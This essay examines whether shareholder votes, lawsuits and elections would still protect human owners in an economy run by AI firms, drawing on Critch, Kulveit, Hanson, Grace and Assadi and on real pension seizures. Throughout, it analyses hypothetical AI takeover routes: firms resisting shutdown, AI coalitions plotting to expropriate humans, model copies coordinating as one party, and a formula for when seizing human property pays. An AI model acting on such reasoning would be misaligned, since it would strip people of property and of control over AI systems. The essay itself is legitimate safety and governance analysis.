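# Human property rights, courts and votes in an economy without human labor or soldiers

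## The question: what would still bind AI-run firms?

People who do not manage a company have three main legal ways to control it. They can vote as shareholders, take it to court, and elect the legislators who write the rules it must follow. These powers developed in economies that needed human workers and states that needed human soldiers. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the powers would still work if AI systems did the jobs, ran the companies and operated the weapons.

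An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems do the work and make the management decisions, whoever owns the shares. In this scenario, many such firms compete and trade with one another, and no single AI controls them. Humans still own shares and land, and they can still sue and vote. But they are all rentiers, people who live on income from property rather than work, and they contribute nothing to any army or police force. The absence of a single dominant AI matters because an AI stronger than everyone else combined would not need courts or contracts.

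In *Give AIs a stake in the future* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that once AI outcompetes people economically, humanity's whole stake in the future depends on whether today's system of laws, contracts and property rights survives. A share in a stock index that has grown a thousandfold is worth something only if the firms in the index still pay human shareholders. A basic income funded by taxes on AI needs a government that can still collect them.

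The economy of 2026 is far from fully automated. *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (CBS News, 2026) illustrates full automation with an invented hammer manufacturer, whose owner replaces the whole staff with robots and AI agents because a competitor already has. The article also notes that humans still take part in all or most decisions in war, and that states still use people to enforce their laws. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts labor's share of American GDP at around 60%, roughly where it has been for over a century, and consumer spending at around 70%, so people still make and buy most of what the economy produces.

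### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story about how an economy of AI-run firms could end in human extinction without anyone intending it. Companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions. The software turns out to do most of a manager's job, later versions do the engineers' jobs, and companies that hold back fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other, until this "production web" needs nothing from any company outside it. Critch loosely describes each firm's aim as maximizing production. The firms retire their workers on generous terms and sell people goods at very low prices. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities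 are too well defended, and supply too many basic needs, for anyone to stop them. Humans die out as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out.

Critch is mainly interested in how competitive pressure, rather than any one villain, drives the story. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same end whoever carries out the steps. The story ends the same way whether the banks fall behind the firms or automate themselves. Shutting down one firm does little good if a rival takes over its customers.

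An obvious objection is that shareholders own these firms and need oxygen too, so they would vote for a change, and that if they didn't, judges and voters would force one.

Critch's story explains why boards, courts and governments each fail to restrain the firms, but some of the explanations are better than others. Board members become unable to tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. That may be so, but it doesn't explain how a firm owned by people came to put production above their lives. Either its AI managers were never loyal to the owners, or the owners stopped supervising them in order to keep up with competitors. The explanation for courts is thin. Lawsuits fail because the goods are cheap and plentiful and the law relies on the consumer welfare standard, which asks whether a company's conduct harms consumers. But this is a test in American competition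 law, and a person with damaged lungs does not sue under competition law. The explanation for governments is the strongest. Regulators demand better reports, some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms and start to boom, and stricter countries follow or decline. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them to survive.

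*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a newer version, in which the institutions work against people rather than fail. Robots gain legal rights comparable to those of humans, join the workforce as legal persons, and come to outnumber humans as consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines rises in some regions. People protest, but they no longer have enough votes or money to have any influence. Both stories are warnings, not forecasts, and neither traces a single complaint through the institutions to show where it would get stuck.

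### A factory and a town

Suppose an automated factory pollutes the air of a town whose residents own part of the factory. They want filters on the chimneys and can try to get them in three ways. The table shows who carries out each step now and who would if AI did all the work.

| Route | Step | Today | If AI did all the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Vote for filters, or for new directors | Shareholders | Shareholders, probably with AI advisers |
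| | Give the order | Human directors | Human directors, or an AI system to which they have delegated |
| | Pay for the filters and fit them | Managers, engineers, fitters | The firm's own AI systems and robots |
| Lawsuit | Bring the claim and trace the fumes | Residents, lawyers, expert witnesses | Residents, with AI lawyers and experts |
| | Order the firm to stop or pay | A human judge | A human judge who relies on AI analysis, or an AI judge |
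| | Freeze accounts or seize equipment if the firm refuses | Bank staff, bailiffs, police | AI-run banks, machine bailiffs and police |
| Election | Choose legislators who favor an emissions limit | Voters | Human voters, perhaps alongside AI voters |
| | Write the limit | Legislators and their staff | Legislators working from AI drafts |
| | Measure the smoke and withdraw the permit | Inspectors and officials | AI inspectors |
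| | Close a plant that runs without a permit | Police, power company staff | Machine police, an AI-run power company |

None of these routes is easy even now. The residents own only part of the factory, and shareholders who live elsewhere may prefer dividends to filters. In large American companies, shareholder votes on specific matters such as filters are usually advisory, though shareholders can decide who sits on the board. If the factory installs the filters, a dirtier competitor may undersell it, a small-scale example of the competitive pressure Critch describes.

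Still, the right-hand column shows that in each route humans take the first step, which only states what they want through a ballot or a claim, while AI takes the step that changes the factory. In the share route, that AI belongs to the firm the residents are trying to control.

Today people work at every point in between, and they have stakes and opinions of their own. The factory's workers breathe the same air and can strike over it. Kulveit and colleagues stress that officials apply the law with discretion and that police and soldiers can refuse an order. They distinguish explicit ways of steering institutions, such as voting, from the implicit influence people have because institutions need their work. They think the implicit kind is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. Replacing these people with AI could also bring benefits. Human inspectors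 take bribes and human bailiffs lose paperwork, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state run largely by AI might have less petty corruption and better services. But the town's air would then depend on whether an AI inspector or an AI-run bank had a reason to act on a human's complaint.

### Two answers

One answer is that the three powers would persist, out of habit and mutual interest. Everyone already treats the share register as the record of who owns what, and AI-run firms would need property and contracts among themselves, so it would be easiest for them to keep the existing system. An AI running a factory, for example, would obey court rulings because it would need others to obey them when a supplier cheats it. Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer law to values*, compares living among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell and mostly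 needs the locals to be law-abiding enough to respect property. If robots keep the peace with humans by the same law that they use among themselves, Hanson thinks, human savings should buy a comfortable place in their world, if not a central one. Guive Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, adds that seizing property even from humans who live entirely off what they own would weaken the property rights that AI systems rely on.

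The other answer is that law ultimately depends on enforcement capacity, the ability to make others comply with a rule, by force or by withholding something they need. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens largely because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If that need goes, votes and lawsuits lose the leverage that backed them, and people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment, and it requires no sudden takeover. On this view, a court order against the factory matters only if someone can make the factory comply, and a town with no labor to withdraw and no police of its own cannot.

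Katja Grace, in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack in smaller conflicts. If this group, an enforcing coalition, holds most of the power in a society and its members side with the victim when someone breaks a rule, a weak person needs no force of their own. Nearly everybody already relies on this, since no ordinary resident could fight off a chemical company alone. Both sides of the disagreement can therefore accept that rules need enforcers and that humans in the scenario could not supply them. They differ over whether a coalition made up mostly of AI systems would go on defending humans. Grace thinks it might, so long as most of the power stays committed. She worries about a dividing line, an obvious boundary between groups at which everyone can expect the protection of the law to stop, and the boundary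 between humans and machines would be a rather obvious one.

The factory example also shows a gap in the persistence answer. AI-run firms have their own reasons to want secure shares and working courts, but it is much less clear why they would want human elections or clean air. A firm may well respect a resident's title to her house to protect its own title to its land, while its pollution makes the house unfit to live in.

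### Four ways to lose

People could lose in this scenario in at least four ways, and evidence about one is often no evidence about another.

Expropriation is taking property from its owners without full payment, by force or by a change of law. A legislature that cancelled all human-owned shares would expropriate the town. This is the most visible way the town could lose, and the one the persistence answer addresses most directly.

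Dilution here means that a group's share of total wealth shrinks because other wealth grows faster, even though nobody takes anything from the group. (In company law, the word refers to issuing new shares.) Suppose, for example, that human wealth grows 5% a year and total wealth grows 10%. After $t$ years the human share has been multiplied by $(1.05/1.10)^t$, so after 15 years it has roughly halved, although human wealth has doubled. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence over what the economy does. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until necessities become unaffordable. Dilution can lead to absolute disempowerment, since the townspeople could own more every year and still lose every auction for the fields around them.

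The third way is to change the rules lawfully without transferring any property titles. For example, the legislature raises the emissions limit, or gives AI systems the vote, as in the story by Critch and Tsimerman. The boundary between this and expropriation is blurry, because a land tax that no human resident could pay would legally take their houses about as thoroughly as soldiers would.

A title, court or election is hollowed out when it survives in form but no longer decides outcomes. For example, the town wins its shareholder vote and the directors pass on the order, but the factory's AI systems return a report on air quality that no resident can check. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who nominally decide but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Critch's bewildered board members are in the same position. It is hard to tell when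 hollowing out happens, and the people affected may not notice it.

### Loyal and disloyal enforcers

Much depends on whether the AI systems would obey court orders even though no human could compel them to, which the scenario so far leaves open. If the machine bailiff carries out the court's order against the factory, humans can still enforce the law through it, and someone who thinks law rests on enforcement can expect the order to bind the factory. The remaining dangers are mostly less visible. Loyal enforcers enforce whatever the law is, so they offer no protection against dilution or an unfavorable new statute. Kulveit and colleagues point out that institutions can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions.

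It also matters which humans the machines are loyal to. A government that depends on human police cannot antagonize them too much, and they may refuse to fire on their neighbors. If the government's machines always obey it, people lose that protection, even though every machine is loyal to some human.

If the enforcers are not loyal to humans and pursue their own aims, only habit and mutual interest protect human property. For this harder case, Assadi argues that even an AI that wanted only paperclips might do better to work, invest and buy them than to risk a revolt, provided that it could not win alone. The town's residents would keep their shares for as long as AI systems with no concern for them judged that taking the shares would make the systems' own holdings less secure.

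## Retired people: owners who no longer work

Retired people already live much as everyone would in the scenario. They live on savings and pensions, they do no paid work, and armies don't recruit them. Yet younger and stronger people rarely band together to rob them. Hanson and Patel both take this as a reason to think humans could live safely among far more capable AI systems.

### A country to retire in

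Hanson, an economist, based his 2009 argument on a comparison between robots and foreigners. Someone forced to emigrate would want a country that valued their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. They would hardly look for one whose people are weak and slow-witted, or choose one by how its people answer surveys about their values. Until robots are vastly more capable than people, he argues, people should likewise want them to be as able as possible, because able partners are more productive. He compares the stage after that to retirement.

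In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, an April 2010 essay, Hanson drew practical advice from his case for a shared law. He recommended that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances include both, and that their shared institutions make as few formal distinctions between them as possible. He pointed out that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently.

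He also mentioned the danger that, in a democracy, enough immigrants could vote to overturn the law under which the natives prosper. About robots, he said little more than that people might prefer them to vote like everyone else, if they vote at all. But humans lose this way in the story by Critch and Tsimerman.

A real retiree abroad also has a passport, a consulate and usually a country to go back to, but moving can still be expensive. Britain raises its state pension every year for pensioners at home and in countries with which it has agreements, such as Spain and the United States. It freezes the pensions of nearly half a million others, most of them in Australia, Canada and New Zealand, who still receive their pensions but can buy a little less with them each year. The European Court of Human Rights found this lawful in 2010. Until 2024, Britons also lost the right to vote after 15 years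 abroad, but that cannot fully explain the freeze, since the rule applied to those in Spain too.

Patel's 2025 essay bases the comparison on taxes instead of savings, with AI systems supporting humans as American workers support the old. He estimates that someone with a six-figure income gives up roughly 20% of it to older people. That looks about right. Payroll taxes for Social Security (the public pension) and Medicare (public health insurance for the old) come to 15.3% of wages, counting the employer's half, though the Social Security part applies only up to an annual earnings ceiling. Some income tax also goes to Medicare. Very few people would voluntarily give a fifth of their pay to a 70-year-old stranger. Patel says they pay because becoming an outlaw or leaving the country where their business is doing well would be worse. He thinks AI systems might pay for the same reason, as long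 as the tax isn't 99% and the law lets them work.

This explains why a single taxpayer obeys, but not why the tax exists. Working-age people make up most of the American electorate and nearly all of the country's tax officials and police, so workers are in effect taxing themselves. In Patel's version for AI, humans would tax systems that do all the work, including collecting the tax.

### What American retirees own

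Older Americans are richer than average, and the gap has grown. Households headed by someone aged 75 or over had 5% more wealth than the average household in 1983 and 55% more in 2022, according to NBER's *Shifting Wealth of US Age Groups* (2025), a summary of work by the economist Edward Wolff. They gained from rising house and share prices and had paid off more of their mortgages. People over 70 hold 31% of household wealth, up from 19% in 1989, according to Federal Reserve data reported by Fortune (2025).

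So people who don't work have gained ground on people who do, the opposite of dilution. But this is weak evidence about people who would live off their assets permanently, because most people over 75 in 2022 were in mid-career in 1983. Each generation retires with savings from its wages, which no new generation could do in a fully automated economy. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, expects the value of assets to grow about as fast as a robot economy that might double every month, so people who already owned enough could keep up. He adds that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

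The averages also don't show how unevenly this wealth is divided. The richest tenth of American families own 69% of it, according to the Congressional Budget Office (2026), but only 60% if expected Social Security benefits are counted, because those benefits are a larger share of what poorer families have.

The law protects retirement accounts more strongly than Social Security benefits. The money in a 401(k), a personal retirement account that workers get through their employer, belongs to the worker. Employers must keep it in trust, apart from the company's own assets, and the Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation. Nobody owns their future Social Security benefits in this sense. When Congress created the program in 1935, it reserved the right to change benefits, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that paying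 into the program creates no property right. Still, Congress has been very careful with the program. In 1983 it raised the retirement age so gradually that the change takes full effect only in 2027.

One reason is that older people vote at high rates. In the 2020 presidential election, 71.9% of Americans aged 65 or over said they had voted, against 48% of those aged 18 to 24, according to census surveys cited in AARP's *Older Voters Have a Growing Voice at the Ballot Box*. The older group made up a little over a fifth of adults and cast roughly a quarter of the votes. Everyone else together could still outvote them three to one, so they need allies among the people who pay for them.

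### Three governments that took pension savings

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a later post on the philosopher David Chalmers's work, Hanson proposes enforcing retirement and bequest contracts strongly and consistently as the most promising way to limit conflict between people and superintelligent machines. Such contracts would let older generations save for later and pay younger ones to keep up old loyalties. If enforcement were deeply entrenched, he argues, later generations would hesitate to break these contracts for fear that the rest of contract law would unravel too. Three elected governments have taken retirement savings on a large scale since 2008, and these cases offer some evidence of how much other contract law unravels as a result.

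From 1994, Argentine workers could pay their pension contributions into personal accounts run by private fund managers. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner proposed moving all the accounts to the state, and Congress passed the law a month later. About $30 billion, held for some 9.5 million people, went to the state pension agency. The government said it was rescuing savers from market losses and high fees, while critics said it needed the money to pay its debts. Savers lost their accounts and joined the state pension system, and the law guaranteed that their benefits would be no worse. The Supreme Court never restored the accounts, though in 2016 it ordered the agency to repay one saver's voluntary contributions. High inflation has since reduced the real value of Argentine state pensions several times.

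Hungary's government relied more on pressure. About three million workers belonged to compulsory private pension funds, and in late 2010 the government began to redirect their contributions to the budget. In December parliament passed a law that moved each worker's savings to the state unless the worker opted out in person by the end of January 2011. Under this law, those who opted out would earn no further state pension, although their employers would still pay state pension contributions for them. About 97% of savers let the state take their money, nearly 3,000 billion forints (some $14 billion) in total. In return, the state credited them as if they had always belonged to its pension system and paid them whatever their fund had earned above inflation. The Constitutional Court could do little, because in November 2010 parliament had taken away most of its power to strike down budget and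 tax laws. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a saver's complaint as inadmissible.

In February 2014 Poland took 51.5% of the assets of its private pension funds, about 153 billion zloty ($50 billion), and transferred them to the state's Social Insurance Institution. Most of these assets were Polish government bonds, which the state cancelled, reducing the public debt. Each saver got a credit of the same value in an account at the institution, and the credit rises with the size of the economy. Workers could choose to keep sending part of their future contributions to a private fund, and around 2.5 million did. In November 2015 the Constitutional Tribunal upheld the transfer, reasoning that compulsory pension contributions are public money. It struck down little apart from a ban on advertising by the funds.

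Whether these were expropriations depends on whether the savers owned the accounts, which the Polish tribunal denied, and on what a promise from the state is worth. Some savers may have lost nothing, since a Pole whose credit grows with the economy might do as well as one who kept shares. But in all three countries, people who had held shares and bonds through a fund ended up with a claim on future governments. This moved them from the kind of retirement Hanson describes, living on savings, to the kind Patel describes, living on what others agree to pay.

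Contract law kept working in all three countries. Argentine shares fell sharply on the news, but people went on signing leases and collecting debts, and the same savers kept their houses and bank deposits. Compulsory pension accounts were a separate legal category, and all three systems were less than twenty years old, so each government could take from them without alarming the owners of other property. This supports Hanson's advice to avoid separate institutions and to entrench the contracts. It also weakens his hope that fear of a general breakdown would deter a government from breaking contracts. A government run by AI systems could start by taking a kind of property that only humans hold, and personal retirement accounts would be an obvious choice.

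Most of the savers were still of working age. They could strike and vote, and their relatives served in the police and the army. The government took their accounts anyway, but this leverage probably helps to explain why they got something in return. A government that faces another election would find it hard to take $14 billion from three million voters without offering them anything.

### Why workers support the old

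Grace warns in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* that the safety of the old is poor evidence for the strength of law. She suspects that most people would refuse to rob a powerless minority even if they could do it without risk. If so, old people would be fairly safe under weak laws too, and we could infer little from their safety about how AI systems without that reluctance would treat humans. She would rather look at people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, certain foreigners, hated minorities and the dead. Her impression is that even they usually fare much better than they would without law, but she says she hasn't looked into it extensively.

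Ephram Nestor, who lost the 1960 Supreme Court case, fits her description rather well. He came to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913, paid Social Security taxes for 19 years and qualified for a pension in 1955. In 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. It then stopped his pension of $55.60 a month under a law that Congress had passed in 1954, long after he left the party. The Court upheld this by five votes to four. Nestor had no public sympathy and was clearly different from other pensioners, who had little reason to worry about their own checks because hardly any of them were deported former Communists. A single case proves little, but it suggests that public sympathy gives pensions some of their security.

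Workers also have more selfish reasons to support the old, and some of these would carry over to AI systems better than others.

In an economy without human labor or soldiers, humans would start with more voting power than today's pensioners, because they would cast all the votes instead of a quarter of them. They would lose this advantage if AI systems got the vote. Pensioners can also rely on working-age officials and police officers to carry out election results, while humans in this scenario would have to rely on machines.

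If the government cut pensions, many working families would have to support their retired parents themselves. So even workers who don't care about elderly strangers have a reason to defend pensions. Conventional AI systems have no parents to support, so they would lack this reason. Brain emulations, which are computer models of particular people's brains, might still care about some retired people, because they would share the memories and feelings of the people scanned, perhaps including affection for living relatives. Hanson expects that emulations could take over most work long before conventional AI can, but conventional AI has advanced much faster than he predicted, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Developers might instead train AI systems to care about people as a child cares about a parent. Human property would then depend on the machines' affection, and Patel calls it naive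 to rely on that.

The last reason is that workers expect to grow old themselves. Hanson describes a counterpart among emulations. In his account, their minds grow less flexible after a working life that feels to them like a century or two, and they then retire and run at a slower speed. Wars and revolutions among the fast emulations would threaten them as much as humans, so he expects the retired emulations to help humans keep the peace. The same could be true of conventional AI. Newer models replace older ones within a year or two, and a replaced system with savings would be a rentier too and might well want a law that protects owners who can no longer compete. This would help humans only if AI systems owned property and cared what happened to them after they stopped working.

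Expecting to grow old doesn't stop people from robbing the old. A thief of 30 has almost no influence on whether people will still respect property when he is 70, so concern for his own old age gives him little reason not to steal. Human societies solve this collectively. Legislatures set pensions and the taxes that pay for them, and the police deal with thieves. AI systems that worried about their own retirement could do the same, but nothing would oblige them to include humans. They could pass a law that protects the savings of superseded AI systems but not those of humans.

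## The Alaska thought experiment: would the strong spare the weakest owners?

Assadi thinks AI systems would have selfish reasons to protect human savings along with their own. To argue this in *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 states don't take Alaska's wealth and share it out. He estimates that wealth at roughly $1 trillion, excluding what the federal government owns there.

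A trillion dollars split among some 340 million Americans comes to about $3,000 each, and only about 740,000 Alaskans would lose by it. The law forbids the seizure, but the other states could amend the Constitution, which takes only 38 states once Congress has proposed the amendment. Alaska couldn't win a civil war over it either. Assadi accepts that the seizure doesn't happen partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the bigger reason is that taking everything from one group would destroy everyone's trust in property.

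Once a majority has stripped one group of everything, all other owners have to wonder whether a later majority will pick them. Even owners who are never robbed end up worse off, because people who may lose what they build stop building, and there is less to buy. Assadi's main example is Russia's economic collapse under war communism. Owners who foresee this will leave the weakest owner alone, even if they don't care about her and could easily rob her. This holds even if she doesn't work or fight. Assadi therefore concludes that AI systems that own property and depend on one another's work should let idle humans keep their shares and land.

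Assadi wants the law to let the AI systems earn wages and own things, because they must have something to lose. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) propose similar rights, but according to Assadi they expect AI systems to keep hiring humans.

Alaska is a convenient example for Assadi. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, told him in episode *48* that he has reason to worry about what happens to Alaskans because his own position is much like theirs. A very capable AI system would not be in the same position as a human who produces nothing. Alaskans also pump oil, own many guns and have relatives in other states. Assadi answered that he meant Alaska as a hypothetical, not as evidence. That is fair, but it leaves open whether the fear of being next would still protect people without these advantages.

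### Why a majority is hard to turn

Katja Grace's essay on law and uncaring AI suggests that a powerful AI might not rob humans if many other AI systems have committed themselves to siding with victims. A single AI facing a single human would take the person's property if the property, minus the cost of stealing it, was worth more than anything the person could produce with it. Soon after machines overtook people, everybody's property would meet that condition.

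The robber can get away with it only if the holders of most of the power drop that commitment at about the same time. Organizing this is dangerous, because a plotter has to sound out enough of the others to form a majority before any of them reports the plot. Anyone approached can expect to be punished just for keeping quiet, and so has good reason to report it. As the plot grows, the rest are more likely to notice it and more eager to punish it. Grace thinks none of this is specific to humans.

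Even if the plot succeeded, the winners would belong to a smaller group that had already robbed a minority once, and they would all expect the next plot to find recruits more easily. The strongest might be sure that they would never become victims, but they would still need a majority, and many of the people they had to recruit could not be so sure.

On this account, the number of separate parties it takes to assemble most of the power matters much more than how far the strongest AI systems surpass humans. Grace notes that three agents with half the power between them could organize a takeover more easily than millions could. This is a reason to worry about AI in particular, because a developer can run a single model as millions of copies. If the copies reason alike and trust one another, they may amount to one party. A plotter could then need the agreement of only a handful of parties, even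 in an economy with a trillion AI workers.

Those who want to take a minority's property can also recruit a majority safely, by introducing a bill. Grace would count a statute that allows people to rob one minority as a breach of the law, because she uses "law" to mean the protection of the weak, not whatever is in the statute book. But the bill's sponsors can count their supporters openly and withdraw it if there are too few, and nobody goes to prison for voting yes. The Hungarian government took three million people's pension savings without needing a conspiracy. The danger of plotting therefore protects human property much better against a coup than against a vote. Against a vote, humans would have to rely mainly on the other AI systems' fear that their own property would be taken next.

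### Which AI systems would expect to be next?

Assadi told Filan that this fear would come naturally if AI systems differed a lot in ability. He imagined three grades, from A, the weakest, to C, the most capable. All three do useful work, and humans rank below them. If the B and C systems seized everything humans owned, the A systems would notice that they were now at the bottom.

Filan objected that the stronger systems could rob only those owners who produce nothing. Humans would produce nothing and A systems would produce something, so robbing the humans need not alarm the A systems. Assadi replied that better models would one day replace the A systems and make them rentiers too, so a rule that lets the strong rob the unproductive would also threaten them.

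The weaker systems could also deter the best ones from robbing humans. Filan supposed that the best AI systems made up 60% of the workforce, weaker ones the other 40%, and humans none of it. If the best systems robbed the humans, the weaker ones might strike, or demand more pay for work whose rewards they might never enjoy. Assadi thinks the best systems could survive a general strike but that labor would cost them more, so the robbery wouldn't be worth it. If he is right, even AI systems with nothing to fear for themselves would leave human property alone. But the weaker systems would strike only if they thought the humans had been robbed for being weak or useless, rather than for being human.

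### Copies, upgrades and a last generation

Filan pointed out that the best AI systems could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which would also end the strike. The other 49 states could not gain in this way from conquering Alaska, because conquest would not give them extra copies of their own citizens.

Assadi replied that human conquerors can raise more children on captured land, and that computers are much easier to wreck than land. Weaker AI systems could threaten to blow up the data center they run on, leaving nothing to steal. Filan expected the owners of very valuable computers to guard them better, and both agreed that the question was open. Assadi also argued that small models are cheaper to run, so an economy might always need them for simple, repetitive work, and a conqueror who destroyed the current ones would have to build replacements.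 This protects small models' jobs more than their property, because the replacements would start with nothing and the conqueror would keep whatever the old ones had owned. However, the new models would know what had happened to their predecessors and might want to be paid in advance.

An AI system that developers can keep upgrading need never become obsolete, so it has less reason to protect those who are obsolete. Assadi asked why the same technology couldn't upgrade humans. Filan thought AI would be easier to improve, because developers can record how they trained a system, examine all its parts and design it with later changes in mind, while evolution did nothing of the kind for the brain. Assadi suggested that a digital emulation of a person would share many of these advantages. But people who could keep up this way would still be working, so they would need less protection than the rentiers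 in this scenario. The bad case for rentiers is that AI systems can keep upgrading and humans can't. Assadi says his proposal doesn't rely on human upgrades, but without them it relies on some AI systems falling behind.

Filan also wondered what would happen when progress stopped. Some generation of AI might make the best possible use of every atom, and it would then have no reason to fear being replaced by a better one. Assadi thinks that this is a long way off and might not end obsolescence anyway. Much of the past century's growth came from better ways of running large organizations, and the best way to organize a company could keep changing after technology had reached its physical limits. Fashions could change too, so the AI systems that were best at making one kind of rubber bracelet might lose their work when 12-year-olds started wanting another kind. He admits that this is very speculative,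 and it isn't convincing, because a system that can design a perfect engine can presumably learn to make a new bracelet.

If AI systems knew which generation would be the last, even the first might have no reason to spare humans. Suppose everyone knew that the tenth generation would be the last. It could rob all earlier generations without fear of a successor. The ninth would expect to be robbed whatever it did, so it would gain nothing by sparing humans. The eighth could foresee that and reason the same way, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. It fails if nobody knows which generation will be the last, because each generation then has some chance of facing a successor that might copy its restraint. Assadi's argument therefore allows progress to end, but it requires AI systems to stay unsure when that will happen and to think that it is probably not close.

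The restraint could also break down by accident. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of expropriating somebody, and that after the first case the others would have less reason to hold back. With 100 AI systems acting independently, the chance that at least one does it is $1 - 0.995^{100}$, or 39%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but answered that AI systems might police one another because they would all suffer if the property system failed. The outcome would then depend on how the others responded to the first robbery. If they punished the robber and returned the humans' property, they would strengthen everyone's confidence in the law.

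Assadi does not claim that property rights would make humans safe in every case. He told Filan he would put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5% to 10% if governments followed his advice, and perhaps twice as high if they didn't. Both figures are guesses. He thinks much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated society of them, that quickly outgrows the rest of the world economy and no longer needs anyone else's work.

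### A line between humans and machines

AI systems would fear the precedent only if they thought that robbing humans made it more likely that they would be robbed too. Grace warns that a clear dividing line between humans and machines could convince them that it doesn't.

She gives two reasons. With a clear line between humans and AI systems, the AIs don't need to plot together, because one that attacks humans can expect the others to take its side. The line can also make the robbery look like a special case. If no equally obvious line divides the AI systems themselves, they have a natural place to stop after seizing human property, and nobody has much reason to expect a second seizure. Like Hanson, she advises mixing humans and AI systems and giving them the same laws. She thinks a great variety of machines, and of mixtures of humans and machines, would also help blur the line.

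Assadi takes up the same worry in *The case for AI property rights*. He treats secure property as what game theorists call a focal point, an arrangement that people settle on because each expects the others to. He then considers three arrangements that AI systems might settle on instead, in which property rights belong only to one superintelligent AI, only to those with superhuman powers of coordination, or only to AI systems.

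Assadi accepts that a single AI able to do everything alone would have no reason to spare anyone. He thinks rights reserved for super-coordinators are less likely. Even perfectly rational parties fail to reach agreements when they hide what they know or cannot bind themselves to keep a promise, and AI systems would still have these problems. A neural network is about as hard to read as a brain, so AI systems may not be able to earn one another's trust by showing their source code, as some people expect. The parties to a treaty might jointly build another AI to enforce it, but one of them could hide a back door in that AI. He also points out that Amazon coordinates on a vastly larger scale than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it does not take his ice cream.

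He argues against rights for AI systems alone on the grounds that most natural boundaries between groups don't lead to war, and that very few wars aim at extermination. Humans and AI systems would work in the same organizations, so any fighting might well be between alliances of both. He thinks that if anything makes the boundary between humans and AI systems dangerous, it will be denying AI systems rights. Rebelling slaves have sometimes killed free people indiscriminately, and AI systems that people treated as slaves would have an obvious common enemy.

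This is persuasive as long as both sides want human allies. Assadi adds that once humans are more fully obsolete, the rival alliances might consist entirely of AI systems. He means that humans could lose their property even if AI systems did not unite against them. An alliance without human members has little reason to defend human property, and rival alliances could agree to divide it between them even if they disagreed about everything else.

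One of Assadi's own examples also supports Grace's warning. He regards the British colonization of Tasmania as the most plausible case in which it was rational to take everything from another people. In the early 19th century, British colonists took the island from its Aboriginal people, killed many of them and moved most of the survivors to a smaller island. Assadi emphasizes that the technological gap was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a legal system. But the colonists kept respecting one another's title deeds. They knew who counted as an owner and who didn't, so they could rob the Aboriginal Tasmanians without making their own farms less secure. Assadi hopes that humans and AI systems will have lived under the same property law for a long time before the gap between them becomes that wide.

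Filan applied the argument about the fear of being next to people. They can foresee that something more capable than them may be coming, so they might treat pigs well to set a good example, but they don't. Assadi replied that animals don't respect anyone's life in return, and that most people have never considered the argument, while AI systems could not avoid it. But the pigs' behavior should make no difference if the aim is to impress a future AI. Filan's impression was also that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, though they have had every chance to consider the argument. Assadi said he might go back to being a vegetarian.

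### The price of a precedent

To protect human property, the fear would have to outweigh what AI systems could gain by taking it. Suppose humans hold a share $s$ of all wealth, and AI systems could take it at no cost and divide it in proportion to what they already own. Each system's wealth would be multiplied by $1/(1-s)$. If humans hold 10%, that is $1/0.9$, a gain of about 11%.

The drawback is the precedent. Let $r$ be the rate at which the AI systems discount future income, and let $p$ be the extra risk per year, created by the seizure, that they lose everything. A steady income of 1 a year is worth $1/r$ today if it is safe, and about $1/(r+p)$ if it might stop. Seizure pays if

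$$\frac{1}{1-s}\cdot\frac{1}{r+p} > \frac{1}{r}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p < \frac{rs}{1-s}.$$

With a discount rate of 5% and a human share of 10%, the limit is 0.56 percentage points a year, so the AI systems should leave human property alone if taking it would add more than about one chance in 180 each year of losing their own. If humans hold only 1%, the limit falls to 0.05 points, or about one chance in 2,000. A smaller human share would therefore make taking human property less tempting.

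These low limits support Assadi's argument, because an AI that took the precedent at all seriously would hold back. But the limits depend heavily on how much the AI cares about the future. If its income grew by 4% a year, the effective discount rate would be only 1%, and the limit for a human share of 10% would drop to 0.11 points. An AI that expected its developer to delete it within a couple of years might discount the future at 50% a year, and for the same share it would accept up to 5.6 points of extra risk. The deterrent works best on AI systems that expect to keep their property for a long time.

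The limit also depends on who gets the proceeds. If AI systems with half of all wealth seized the humans' 10% and shared none with the other AI systems, they would become 20% richer, and their limit would rise to 1 point. But they would also have shown the others that they were willing to act alone.

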